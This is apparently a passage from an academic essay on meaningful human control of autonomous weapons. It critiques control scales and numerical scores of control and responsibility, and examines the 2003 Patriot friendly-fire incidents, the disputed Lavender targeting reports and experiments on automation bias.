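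A weapon's user can narrow the possible results in several ways. A weapon carrying one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't reach a city fifty miles away. If a weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, a commander can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are asleep but tanks are still out. She can also require several sensors to agree before it fires, and give it a list of markings it must never strike. Wood holds that if she wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed, and the weapon destroys them, each strike results from her will.

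He contrasts this with "will-offloading", which happens when people defer to a machine's judgement. His main example is decision-support software that recommends targets. Because the recommendation comes first, it influences everything the human then thinks about the target, and she may end up, in his words, as one of the "cogs in a machine". This nearly reverses the order of the levels. An officer who picks from a list at level 2 without thinking has offloaded her will, while a careful commander who launches a weapon at level 5 has extended hers.

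The contrast is useful, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of weapon as neatly as Wood suggests. He concedes that good design and training can prevent offloading to decision-support software. And a commander who launches an autonomous weapon with the manufacturer's settings, because she assumes the manufacturer knows best, has deferred to someone else's judgement as much as the officer with the list. The important question in both cases is whether the human thought about the strike, and neither the level of control nor the type of weapon guarantees that.

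Amoroso and Tamburrini also count some control exercised before launch, as in their example of a salvo fired at a line of tanks. They accept limits set in advance if the area and time are so narrow that the choice of targets is reliably traceable to a human. Wood expects precautions to become more extensive as the distance or time between launch and impact grows, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Both sides think that control weakens as limits loosen and searches lengthen. They disagree about whether limits can ever be enough for a weapon that searches for its own targets over a wider area.

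Wood's view on that question has difficulty with changes after launch. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that can't distinguish a bulldozer from a tank, choosing a night-time hour when farmers should be asleep. But an air raid hits a village that night, and a farmer drives his bulldozer over to dig out his neighbours. Wood replies to such cases that circumstances can change even between firing a bullet and hitting the target. That is true, but circumstances have hours to change after a loitering munition is launched, compared with about a second for a bullet.

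Wood would add that the commander still controlled her weapon, even if she didn't control the outcome. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air also has meaningful control of his gun and is using it criminally. But if someone can have control with no idea where the bullets will land, requiring control does little to protect the people below, and nearly all their protection has to come from the other rules of IHL. Article 36 asked for control over attacks, which the man with the gun doesn't have.

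Wood's objection does show that Sharkey's scale needs a second dimension. If nobody can intervene, a munition confined to an empty valley for ten minutes and one released over a town for nine hours are both at level 5, but the commander who uses the first has far more control over what happens. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules capture some of this difference through *where* and *how*, but they use it mainly to set the required level and count it as control only in extreme cases.

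Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would replace the word "control". They think the word implies machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and that the human's role moves from control to command as machines do more. In the Australian doctrine they cite, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and her work is to decide and lead. Control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders.

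Their model is "mission command", which goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, its limits and how much risk she will accept, and leaves her subordinates to work out the details. This suits a commander with forty drones, who could not approve every move. She would still have to keep watch after launching them, because monitoring the situation is one of the four functions of mission command that Hepworth and colleagues list.

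But mission command depends on trust between people, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that several of its principles apply to machines only in some contexts. A lieutenant ordered to clear a road by noon can see that the lorries on it are full of refugees, and hold back because she knows what her commander would want. A drone given the same order may not recognise the refugees and, unlike the lieutenant, cannot be tried in court for firing on them, so its commander has to decide in advance much of what the lieutenant could have decided on the spot.

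## Two attempts to put a number on control

Sharkey's levels only rank weapons, and some researchers have tried to measure control on a numerical scale instead. A number lets a reviewer compare very different weapons, but whoever calculates it must first decide which parts of control to count and how much weight to give each.

### A weighted sum of five scores

Nayak, Malik and colleagues proposed such a scale in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. Their scale is for software that a state releases against computer systems, such as a power grid's, and that chooses its own targets and actions within limits the state sets. Assessors give each weapon five scores between 0 and 1.

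| | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | No record of how the weapon behaves | Behaviour described for all conditions of use | 0.25 |
| Predict | The state can't tell what the weapon will select | The state can list the targets in advance | 0.25 |
| Override | No way to abort | A named operator can abort at any moment | 0.30 |
| Time | Actions are irreversible as soon as the state can see them | The state has hours or more to react | 0.10 |
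| Audit | No log survives | An outside body can review every action | 0.10 |

The measure of control is the weighted sum

M = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

Stuxnet, a worm that targeted uranium centrifuges in Iran, scores 0.60, 0.55, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.30, which gives a total of 0.44.

The pass mark depends on the target. Nayak and colleagues imagine a weapon that only just satisfies the law, and use its total as the mark. Its Override score is 1 − 1/R, where R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. Its other four scores equal π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. With the weights above, the pass mark is

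M* = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R)

They set R at 15, so the mark is 0.875 when π is 0.85 and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. They call the mark a "normative design threshold" and acknowledge that no court has adopted their value for R.

It makes sense to demand more control when a target is more likely to be civilian, but nothing in IHL explains why a probability of 0.85 should require a score of exactly 0.85 in record-keeping. At the top of the scale, where a target is certainly civilian, the duty of distinction forbids the attack, yet a weapon with five perfect scores would total 1.00 and pass the mark of 0.98. A pass therefore can't show that an attack is lawful, which is the point of Crootof's floor.

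Nayak and colleagues scored eleven incidents that governments or security companies have attributed to states. All eleven fail, with totals from 0.19 for Industroyer2, which defenders stopped before it did damage, to 0.66 for Volt Typhoon, in which China kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years. The researchers name Override as the main weakness in every case, although in their table NotPetya and WannaCry score lower on Predict. A hypothetical defensive system with a kill switch, full logs and a published legal review scores 0.91. It passes when π is 0.85 but fails when the target is certainly civilian.

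They gave Override the largest weight because the European Union's AI Act and ICRC guidance both stress the ability to stop a system. But they call the figure of 0.30 a "design choice" and found no study in which experts weighed these five things against one another. They designed a panel of 8 to 15 experts to do so but have not convened it. Where public reports didn't cover a point, they gave the lower score. This makes it easier to reach their finding that every incident fails, although they think it counts against that finding.

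As a partial check, they had a large language model score all twelve cases in three separate sessions. The three sets of scores agreed closely with one another but not with the human ones. No real incident got more than 0.37, and the imaginary system got 0.80 to 0.82, which is below the pass mark. So the failures look secure, whereas the one pass depends on who does the scoring. (Three sessions with the same model may also share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that human experts would agree.)

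### What the total lets a weapon trade

A weighted sum is a compensatory rule, meaning that a weapon can lose points on one score and recover them on another. Nayak and colleagues claim that "no dimension can be traded away for a higher total", but they prove only that lowering a score never raises the total by itself. In an example from one of their footnotes, a weapon with 0.60 for Override and 1.00 for everything else totals 0.88 and passes, although the weapon that defines the pass mark has 0.93 for Override.

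The result is worse for Time. A weapon that scores 0 for Time and 1.00 for everything else totals 0.90, so it also passes. Its operator has a stop button that always works, but she can't see what the weapon is doing until it is too late to press the button.

The pass mark, M*, limits how far such trades can go. If every other score is perfect, the lowest passing score on a component with weight w is 1 − (1 − M*)/w. At a pass mark of 0.875, the minimum is 0.58 for Override and 0.50 for Understand and Predict, while either Time or Audit can be zero. At 0.98, the minimums rise to 0.93 for Override, 0.92 for Understand and Predict, and 0.80 for Time and Audit. With a very high pass mark, a rule that lets high scores offset low ones therefore works almost like a set of separate minimums.

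To prevent the remaining trades, Nayak and colleagues require assessors to check each score against its minimum as well as checking the total. This works, but it makes the total redundant. The pass mark is the total for a weapon with exactly the minimum on all five scores, so any weapon that meets every minimum also reaches it. The proposal therefore becomes a set of minimums, and the weights affect only how weapons rank, not which ones pass.

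### The human's share in the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure something different: how much of the outcome comes from the human and not from the machine. They use entropy, which measures uncertainty. Before the toss of a fair coin, nobody can do better than guess, and the entropy is 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. One that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because someone who always bets on heads will usually be right. In general,

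H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Their example is a weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or not a target, after which an operator decides whether to engage. If Y is the machine's classification and X is the operator's decision, her share of the responsibility is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The denominator is an outsider's uncertainty about what she will decide. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the outsider has seen the machine's classification. If she always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and her share is 0. If her decisions are unrelated to the machine's classifications, her share is 1.

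Suppose the machine calls half the objects targets, and the operator agrees with 70% of its target classifications and 70% of its non-target ones. She engages half the objects, so H(X) is 1 bit, H(X|Y) is 0.88 bits, and her share is 88%. Then the army installs a better machine, and she sensibly agrees with it 95% of the time. H(X|Y) falls to 0.29 bits and her share to 29%, even though she is as attentive as before and has the same screen and veto.

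Douer and Meyer prove that if a rational operator knows how good the machine is and has the same priorities as its designers, a better machine always reduces her share. They measure ability by how well the human or the machine can tell targets from other objects. In their numerical example, the operator's share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as she is, and almost disappears once it is more than three times as good. Her share recovers if her priorities are very different from the designers', for instance because she cares much more about sparing civilians. She should then overrule the machine more often, even if it identifies targets better than she does.

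The model assigns the same share to an operator who must approve each attack and to one who can only abort it. Sharkey put these at levels 3 and 4 and thought the difference important because of the time limit on aborting, but the model does not account for time. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile".

Their measure, like the difference test that compared the operator with a wire, doesn't distinguish an expert who checks a machine that is always right from someone who presses the button without looking. Both have a share of 0%, while an operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. The model therefore measures part of the causal component and does not directly measure knowledge or reasons.

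### Inspectors and observers

Real operators aren't perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to act as factory inspectors. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle, which tended to be longer if the item was defective. A red or green light showed whether the machine had classified the item as defective. Half the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one, and all worked with both a poor machine and a good one. Douer and Meyer calculated the students' shares from their decisions and compared them with those of an ideal inspector.

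| Task | Machine | Ideal share | Students' average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% |

The students with the hard task and the good machine kept nearly four times the ideal human share because they overrated their own ability. As a result, they told good items from bad less accurately than the machine did alone, and would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the light. An army that took a large human share as proof of good control would have wrongly judged their control to be good.

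In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two good machines, one of them set so cautiously that only about half of its red lights were correct. The students' actual share was 43% with the ordinary machine, compared with an ideal of 12%, and 85% with the cautious one, compared with an ideal of 73%. Across the two experiments, the correlation between ideal and actual shares was 0.98, but a correlation can be high even when the model predicts 12% and the students take 46%. The model is good at predicting which arrangement will leave people a larger share, but less good at predicting how large that share will be.

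The students also rated their own contribution, and their ratings followed their actual shares closely. But the ratings depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed.

Observers judged responsibility less well than the people doing the task. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), 30 students did the hard task while another student sat behind each of them and watched. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students doing the task rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the poor machine and 2.5 with the good one. The observers gave 4.2 and 3.1, so they lowered their ratings less for the better machine. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may blame people who were right to trust a system. They had seen something similar in a factory control room, where managers held operators more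 responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified. The evidence from workplaces is still thin. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a first application of the model to control-room operators, covered only simple automation and one type of failure. But if the people who investigate a wrongful strike judge as these observers did, they will tend to blame the operator too much, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

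Investigators also couldn't calculate the share for a single wrongful strike, because entropy describes a pattern over many decisions. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two other numbers for such cases. The first measures how much of the operator's view of the situation came from her own information and how much came from the machine's, so it belongs to the epistemic component. The second measures how reasonable her choice was, given everything she knew. It divides e^U for the option she chose by e^U for the best option, where U is the option's expected utility, or how good its results were likely to be.

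The measure of reasonableness depends on the units of utility. If the best option was worth 2 and hers was worth 1, she scores e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If an expert witness values the same options at 20 and 10, she scores about 0.00005. Utility has no natural unit, so the expert would have to justify the choice of scale before a court could interpret the score.

### Two operators with the same average

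Suppose assessors score two operators on the causal, epistemic and normative components of control. Operator A can abort a strike at almost any moment and is free to refuse, but she sees little more than a set of coordinates. Operator B has a blurred picture, a data link that sometimes fails, and superiors who complain when she refuses.

| | Causal | Epistemic | Normative | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
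|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The average counts each component separately, so losing a tenth of a point of knowledge lowers control no more than losing a tenth of a point of power, however little knowledge the operator has left. By this measure, A and B have equal control.

The geometric mean, here the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, fits the view that each component makes the others more useful. Raising A's knowledge from 0.1 to 0.2 increases her overall score from 0.42 to 0.52, while raising her power from 0.9 to 1.0 increases it only to 0.43. With the average, both changes would add the same amount. Under the geometric mean, high scores can still partly make up for a low one. If A's knowledge were 0.3, her higher scores on the other two components would bring her level with B.

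Taking the minimum means that an operator has only as much control as her weakest component allows, so only more knowledge would give A more control. The "evaluation cascade" for scoring the tracing condition also takes the minimum of its four aspects.

If the aim is to stop mistaken strikes, one argument for multiplying the scores doesn't depend on anyone's moral preferences. The epistemic score can be treated as the chance that the operator recognises a mistaken strike, the causal score as the chance that she can then stop it, and the normative score as the chance that she then feels free to do so. She prevents the strike only if all three happen, so A prevents 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 7%, of mistaken strikes, and B prevents about 22%. People who live near the target therefore have good reason to prefer B, even though A and B have the same average score. But the calculation covers only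 the operator's role as a fail-safe. It doesn't show how A's ignorance should affect her blame, or whether a moral agent has really decided on the strike.

Floors apply before the scores are combined. With a floor of 0.3 on each component, A fails and B passes, whichever rule is then used to combine the scores. With a floor of 0.05, meant to exclude only nominal involvement, both pass and are again equal on the average. With a floor of 0.7, both fail. Someone who calls for floors therefore settles very little without specifying how high they should be.

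### Kwik's five elements

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) reviewed official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 and drew five core elements from them: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. "Weaponeering" is a military term for matching a weapon and its settings to the target. Context control means limiting the circumstances in which the weapon operates.

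The five are connected. Kwik notes that a weapon becomes more predictable when its users understand it and its surroundings and control the context. A reviewer for the journal singled out the claim that predictability and accountability are goals of human control rather than parts of it.

If that is right, the elements can replace one another to some extent when they serve the same goal. A commander who doesn't fully understand how a munition recognises ships can confine it to a stretch of sea where there is only one ship. Context control then makes up for part of her lack of awareness, but she still has to know that there are no other ships. Predictability can't replace accountability, however, because an army may know exactly what a weapon will do and still refuse to name anyone who will answer for it. On this reading, Kwik's list calls for letting the means partly compensate for one another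 while setting a minimum for each of the two goals.

### False precision, double counting and gaming

The most familiar objection to such scores is that they are more precise than anyone's judgment can justify. Volt Typhoon scores 0.61 for Override, but an assessor would struggle to explain why it isn't 0.55 or 0.65. This imprecision matters more for a pass mark than for a ranking. The imaginary defensive system's lowest score is 0.85 and no real incident scores above 0.70 on anything, so the system ranks above them all under any weights. But it would fail if assessors lowered each of its scores by 0.04. Douer and Meyer recommend testing how much a result changes when its inputs change, and a rough number that passes such a test can still be useful.

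Adding up scores is a problem when the components depend on one another. Understanding a weapon makes it more predictable, so Understand and Predict partly count the same thing, and together they make up half the weight in Nayak and colleagues' formula. Override and Time are each useless without the other, because an operator needs both an abort switch and time to use it. A better formula could address both problems, for instance by merging Understand with Predict and multiplying Override by Time.

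Finding a common unit is harder. Adding the scores assumes that record-keeping and the power to abort can be measured on the same scale, so that a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. Interpreting the scores as probabilities supplies a unit for preventing mistakes, but nobody has an equivalent for accountability. The objection doesn't apply to floors, because a rule that sets a minimum for each component never trades one for another.

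Governments could also game the score. The treaty text that Nayak and colleagues propose makes a state responsible for the harm its weapon causes, unless the state shows that the weapon exceeded the pass mark and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. States would therefore look for the easiest way to get high scores. Going from no logs to perfect ones adds 0.10 to the total, as much as raising Override from 0.60 to 0.93, and keeping a log is probably much easier than building an abort channel that works inside an enemy's network. A legal minimum for Douer and Meyer's share would be worse, because an army could meet it by giving its operators a less accurate machine. Floors are harder to game, since good logs can't make up for a missing abort channel, but a state can still exaggerate a score that would otherwise fall below its floor.

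Defenders of scoring can reply that people who refuse to state weights still use them. Suppose a committee approves operator A and rejects operator B after a long discussion, without a formula. If its members were weighing the components, and gave power and freedom to refuse equal weight, then they gave knowledge less than a third of the total. If they had written these weights down, a critic could have asked why it matters so little whether the operator knows what she is attacking.

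The reply works against anyone who privately trades the components off, but not against someone who rejects A because no amount of power makes up for not knowing what is at the coordinates, since she isn't weighing knowledge against anything. But she still has to say how much knowledge is enough, and if the rule doesn't specify an amount, the officer who wants to launch will decide.

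## Operators who approve or veto a machine's choice

Whether an operator's approval matters depends on what she does when the machine is wrong. Investigators and journalists have reconstructed a few such cases from recent wars. In experiments, researchers can deliberately give people bad advice and count how many accept it. Both kinds of evidence are relevant to automation bias, which was Sharkey's reason for rejecting weapons that select one target and ask a human to approve it.

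### A minute to decide

The Patriot system fires at aircraft and missiles in one of two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, which the United States built to defend against the first salvo of a nuclear war. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, because Patriot works in a crowded sky where it is easy to mistake one object for another. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews faced ballistic missiles that left too little time for a person to take part in each step.

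Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew on the ground saw a radar symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent the signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

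The crew knew much more than the operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. They knew what their weapon was, what it was supposedly shooting at and why, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the computer. Even the missing transponder reply wasn't independent evidence, because it was already one of the computer's criteria for a hostile missile. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircraft's crew didn't know about.

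Other information might have saved the aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The British investigators thought this picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Waiting would probably have helped too, since the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but it could have killed the battery's crew if the symbol had been right.

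The causal component of control was present, because the crew could have held their fire. The epistemic component was weak, and training had weakened the normative component. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so anyone who suspected that the "missile" was an aircraft had to go against their training to act on the suspicion.

### An order to get ready

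After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before each shot. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Eleven days later a battery near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), following the official summary, reports that the command centre also recorded a missile, and that a second battery then detected it and concluded it was being targeted. Each report made the operators at the other posts more confident. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American F/A-18 pilot.

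On Hawley's account, the officer in charge at the command centre didn't mean to fire. He ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know they were in that mode or forgot it under pressure. The supposed Iraqi missile was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. When the interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the missile, it found the F/A-18.

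The two accounts may describe the same order, but they differ on what went wrong. If the command centre meant to fire, its officers controlled the launch but were mistaken about the target. If Hawley is right, the officer was also mistaken about his own weapon. His order caused the shot although he never decided to shoot, and the second look that the standby rule was meant to guarantee didn't happen. The epistemic component failed on both accounts. Better information about the target would have been enough on the first, but on Hawley's the officer also needed to know which mode the batteries were in.

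The agreement between three posts made matters worse. Suppose each post mistakes a false track for a real missile one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand. If the same interference misleads them all, all three will be wrong one time in ten, but their operators will feel as sure as if they had checked separately. An army therefore gains little by adding a second person to approve a strike if both people look at the same screen.

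### What the inquiries blamed

The British inquiry found eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and the crew's decision to fire was not among them. The programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on types found all over the world, although Iraq's known weapons would have justified much narrower criteria. The planners of the return routes had not allowed for the locations of the Patriot batteries. The crew's training covered generic threats and gave little practice in spotting false alarms. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators likewise found no negligence by the crew.

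The findings on the F/A-18 are less consistent. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command centre, because he could have aborted the interceptor in flight and didn't. A military spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true, since commanders may decline a board's recommendation. Hawley thought the reprimand was undeserved and attributed it to hindsight.

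An earlier study by Hawley, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), traces the causes to years before the war. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but crews' training didn't cover the problem. The Army drilled crews in routines, put inexperienced people in key posts and believed that its success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had proved the system reliable. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, Patriot officers had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. Hawley diagnoses automation bias but warns against blaming operators too much for doing what the Army had taught them.

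The crews' trust is easier to understand in light of Patriot's record. American Patriot units fired on 11 tracks during the invasion, of which nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were allied aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 allied sorties over the same 30 days. Patriot units shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,000 flights, which makes the system look very reliable. But 2 of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. An operator facing a hostile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong, and she can learn almost nothing about that from the error rate per flight. The record was even worse for the crew that shot down the Tornado, because the only "anti-radiation missile" that American Patriots engaged in the war was the Tornado.

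Even these figures don't measure how well the crews checked, because they cover only the tracks that Patriot units fired on and leave out any false alarms that a crew recognised in time. Crews that fired on two false alarms might have rejected fifty others, and so done a difficult job fairly well, or they might have rejected none.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. But it also recorded a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy one, so more human involvement does not always prevent mistakes. Hawley became sceptical that people can supervise such a system at all. The general who asked for his help in 2004 had described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Patriot already had to operate under "positive human control", but in Hawley's experience nobody had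 clearly defined that requirement, and merely having someone at the console was enough to meet it.

### Twenty seconds for each name

The Patriot crews had little time to decide because something seemed to be flying at them. According to one much-disputed report, officers spent even less time approving strikes on people in their homes in Gaza.

Abraham (2024), writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described Lavender as a program that used artificial intelligence to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets. They said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that in the first weeks of the war the army let officers adopt its lists without thoroughly checking the reasons for its choices or the raw intelligence behind them. One officer said that people often served only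 as a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that the person was male. Abraham also alleges that the army knew Lavender made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli military rejects this description. In its reply to *The Guardian*, which had also reported the allegations, it denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It said the "system" was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the army could attack. It added that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm. A few days after the report appeared, a military spokesman defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information, according to UPI (2024).

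The two sides agree that the army had a computerised source of information about suspected militants, and that people were involved before any strike. They disagree about whether software singled out the suspects and how much checking those people did. The second disagreement arises partly because the IDF describes what its directives require, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did. A directive doesn't show that officers followed it, and six people can't show how an army handled thousands of cases. The figure of 20 seconds comes from only one of the six. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, concludes that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a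 large scale.

The allegation is still useful as a hypothetical case. Suppose an officer did spend 20 seconds on each name and checked only the person's sex. She would notice if the program had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man with no connection to Hamas, which is the mistake that matters most. Her approval would involve slightly more judgment than pressing a button when a light comes on, but it would be nominal on the question of whether the man was a fighter. If the alleged error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake, though not all of them were necessarily attacked.

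More time alone would not have helped her, because spending ten minutes confirming that the target was a man would have told her no more about his links to Hamas. She needed both the intelligence behind the recommendation and time to read it, which would have made approvals much slower. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks at an office worker's pace. At an hour each, the same list would take 37,000 hours. Abraham quotes a 2021 book that calls people a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and he attributes the book to the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit. An army that sees its reviewers this way has a motive to make their review minimal.

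A Patriot crew that took longer to decide might have died. An officer who takes longer to review a name usually loses only some speed, although the target may move. Her short reviews are therefore harder to excuse, even if both operators have equally little control.

### When the machine disagrees

Nobody outside the armies knows how many wrong recommendations people rejected in Iraq and Gaza, but experimenters can count them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a rapid series of images with symbols marking enemies and civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and they had to decide from memory whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their minds.

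The first experiment had 135 participants and the second had 423. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their decisions about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and a more humanlike appearance increased trust only modestly. Participants who thought the robot was intelligent were more likely to defer to it.

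Following random advice makes a person who is better than chance less accurate. Someone who is right 70% of the time and gives way in two-thirds of all disagreements, whether or not she is right, ends up right about 57% of the time. But if she thinks that her memory is right 70% of the time and the robot is right 90% of the time, she should change her answer when they disagree. Her mistake is to overestimate the robot's reliability. Patriot crews made a similar mistake, which the Army had encouraged.

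The machine's influence in the experiment was also far from total. Participants kept their own answers in a third or more of the disagreements. They may have had an advantage over real operators, because they gave their own answers before learning the machine's, while a Patriot crew sees the machine's classification first. But the participants had only a glimpse to remember, whereas some real operators have hours of video. They were also not soldiers, and nobody died if they were wrong.

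Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how deference to AI changes with knowledge of it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser, a task closer to that of a Patriot crew. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Deference also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

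If this curve is right, a short course meant to correct automation bias might instead move people from mild suspicion to overconfidence. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time. They did not teach anyone about AI or track how anyone's trust changed over months of operating a system. Their sample was large enough to represent the public of nine countries, but it did not represent the soldiers who operate air defences. Training could make soldiers better than the public at this task or, as the Patriot crews' training suggests, worse.

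Both studies are from 2024 and used mock advisers whose accuracy the researchers controlled. People's trust in AI may have changed since then, so the finding that deference varies with what people believe about the machine is more likely to hold than the percentages. People can also defer too little, as Douer and Meyer's student inspectors did with a good machine.

### Three operators who overrule equally often

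An operator's veto rate does not by itself show whether she is judging the machine's recommendations. If she has approved 98 of every 100, she may be approving them without scrutiny, or the recommendations may usually be good.

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are mistaken, *h* the share of mistaken recommendations she rejects, and *f* the share of correct ones she rejects. Her overall rate of overruling is

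V = e·h + (1 − e)·f

Three operators can have the same V for quite different reasons.

| | Mistaken recommendations (e) | Mistakes she rejects (h) | Correct ones she rejects (f) | Overruled (V) | Mistakes among those she approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Second operator | 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Third operator | 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 10% |

The first catches every mistake, the second catches one in five, and the third does no better than chance. We can't infer from a high rate of overruling that an officer is catching mistakes, either. If 10% of a program's names were wrong, an officer who struck out every tenth name without looking would match the error rate but leave most of the errors in place.

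An operator's control depends on how much more often she rejects mistakes (*h*) than correct recommendations (*f*). If *h* is no higher than *f*, her approval carries no information, and an army could replace her with automatic approval or a random choice. Her control is then nominal in a sense that somebody could test, and the point where the difference between the two rates reaches zero is a real threshold. Above that point, control is a matter of degree. An operator who catches 80% of mistakes has more control than one who catches 20%, but these rates alone don't establish how much is enough.

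An operator with a low *h* may not notice mistakes, or she may notice them and approve anyway because her superiors punish refusals. An army can distinguish the two cases by having operators record their doubts privately before they decide. If operators record doubts but don't refuse, better screens will not help, because the normative component has failed.

### Where a line could go

To measure *h*, an army has to know which recommendations are wrong. It can disconnect the weapon and plant mistakes in the queue. Patriot training already includes something similar. The Defense Science Board recommended that crews train on confusing scenarios with surprises nobody had briefed them on, and the Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses. Hawley reports that instructors now also teach trainees how to question the system's classifications, although the courses have not become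 much longer.

The planted mistakes have to resemble the real ones. If every planted mistake were a woman marked as a target, an officer who checks only whether targets are male would get a perfect score and still approve every man whom the program had marked by mistake. Planted mistakes also have to be about as rare as real ones, because an operator who expects one in every five recommendations will look harder than one who hasn't seen a mistake in months. That rarity makes the test slow, and a short test can't prove that an operator's approval is nominal, because one who misses 20 planted mistakes in a row could still have a true catch rate of up to about 14%.

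To find out whether control declines gradually or fails abruptly, researchers would have to vary the conditions and measure how often operators catch the machine's errors. They could give operators 10 seconds per target, then 20, then a minute, or lengthen the queue, or let the machine be right for a month before it makes a mistake. Neither 2024 experiment did this. The Patriot crews' experience suggests both patterns. Hawley describes a role that changed gradually over 25 years as engineers added automation and skills faded. But moving the switch from semi-automatic to automatic immediately changed what would happen if the operator did nothing.

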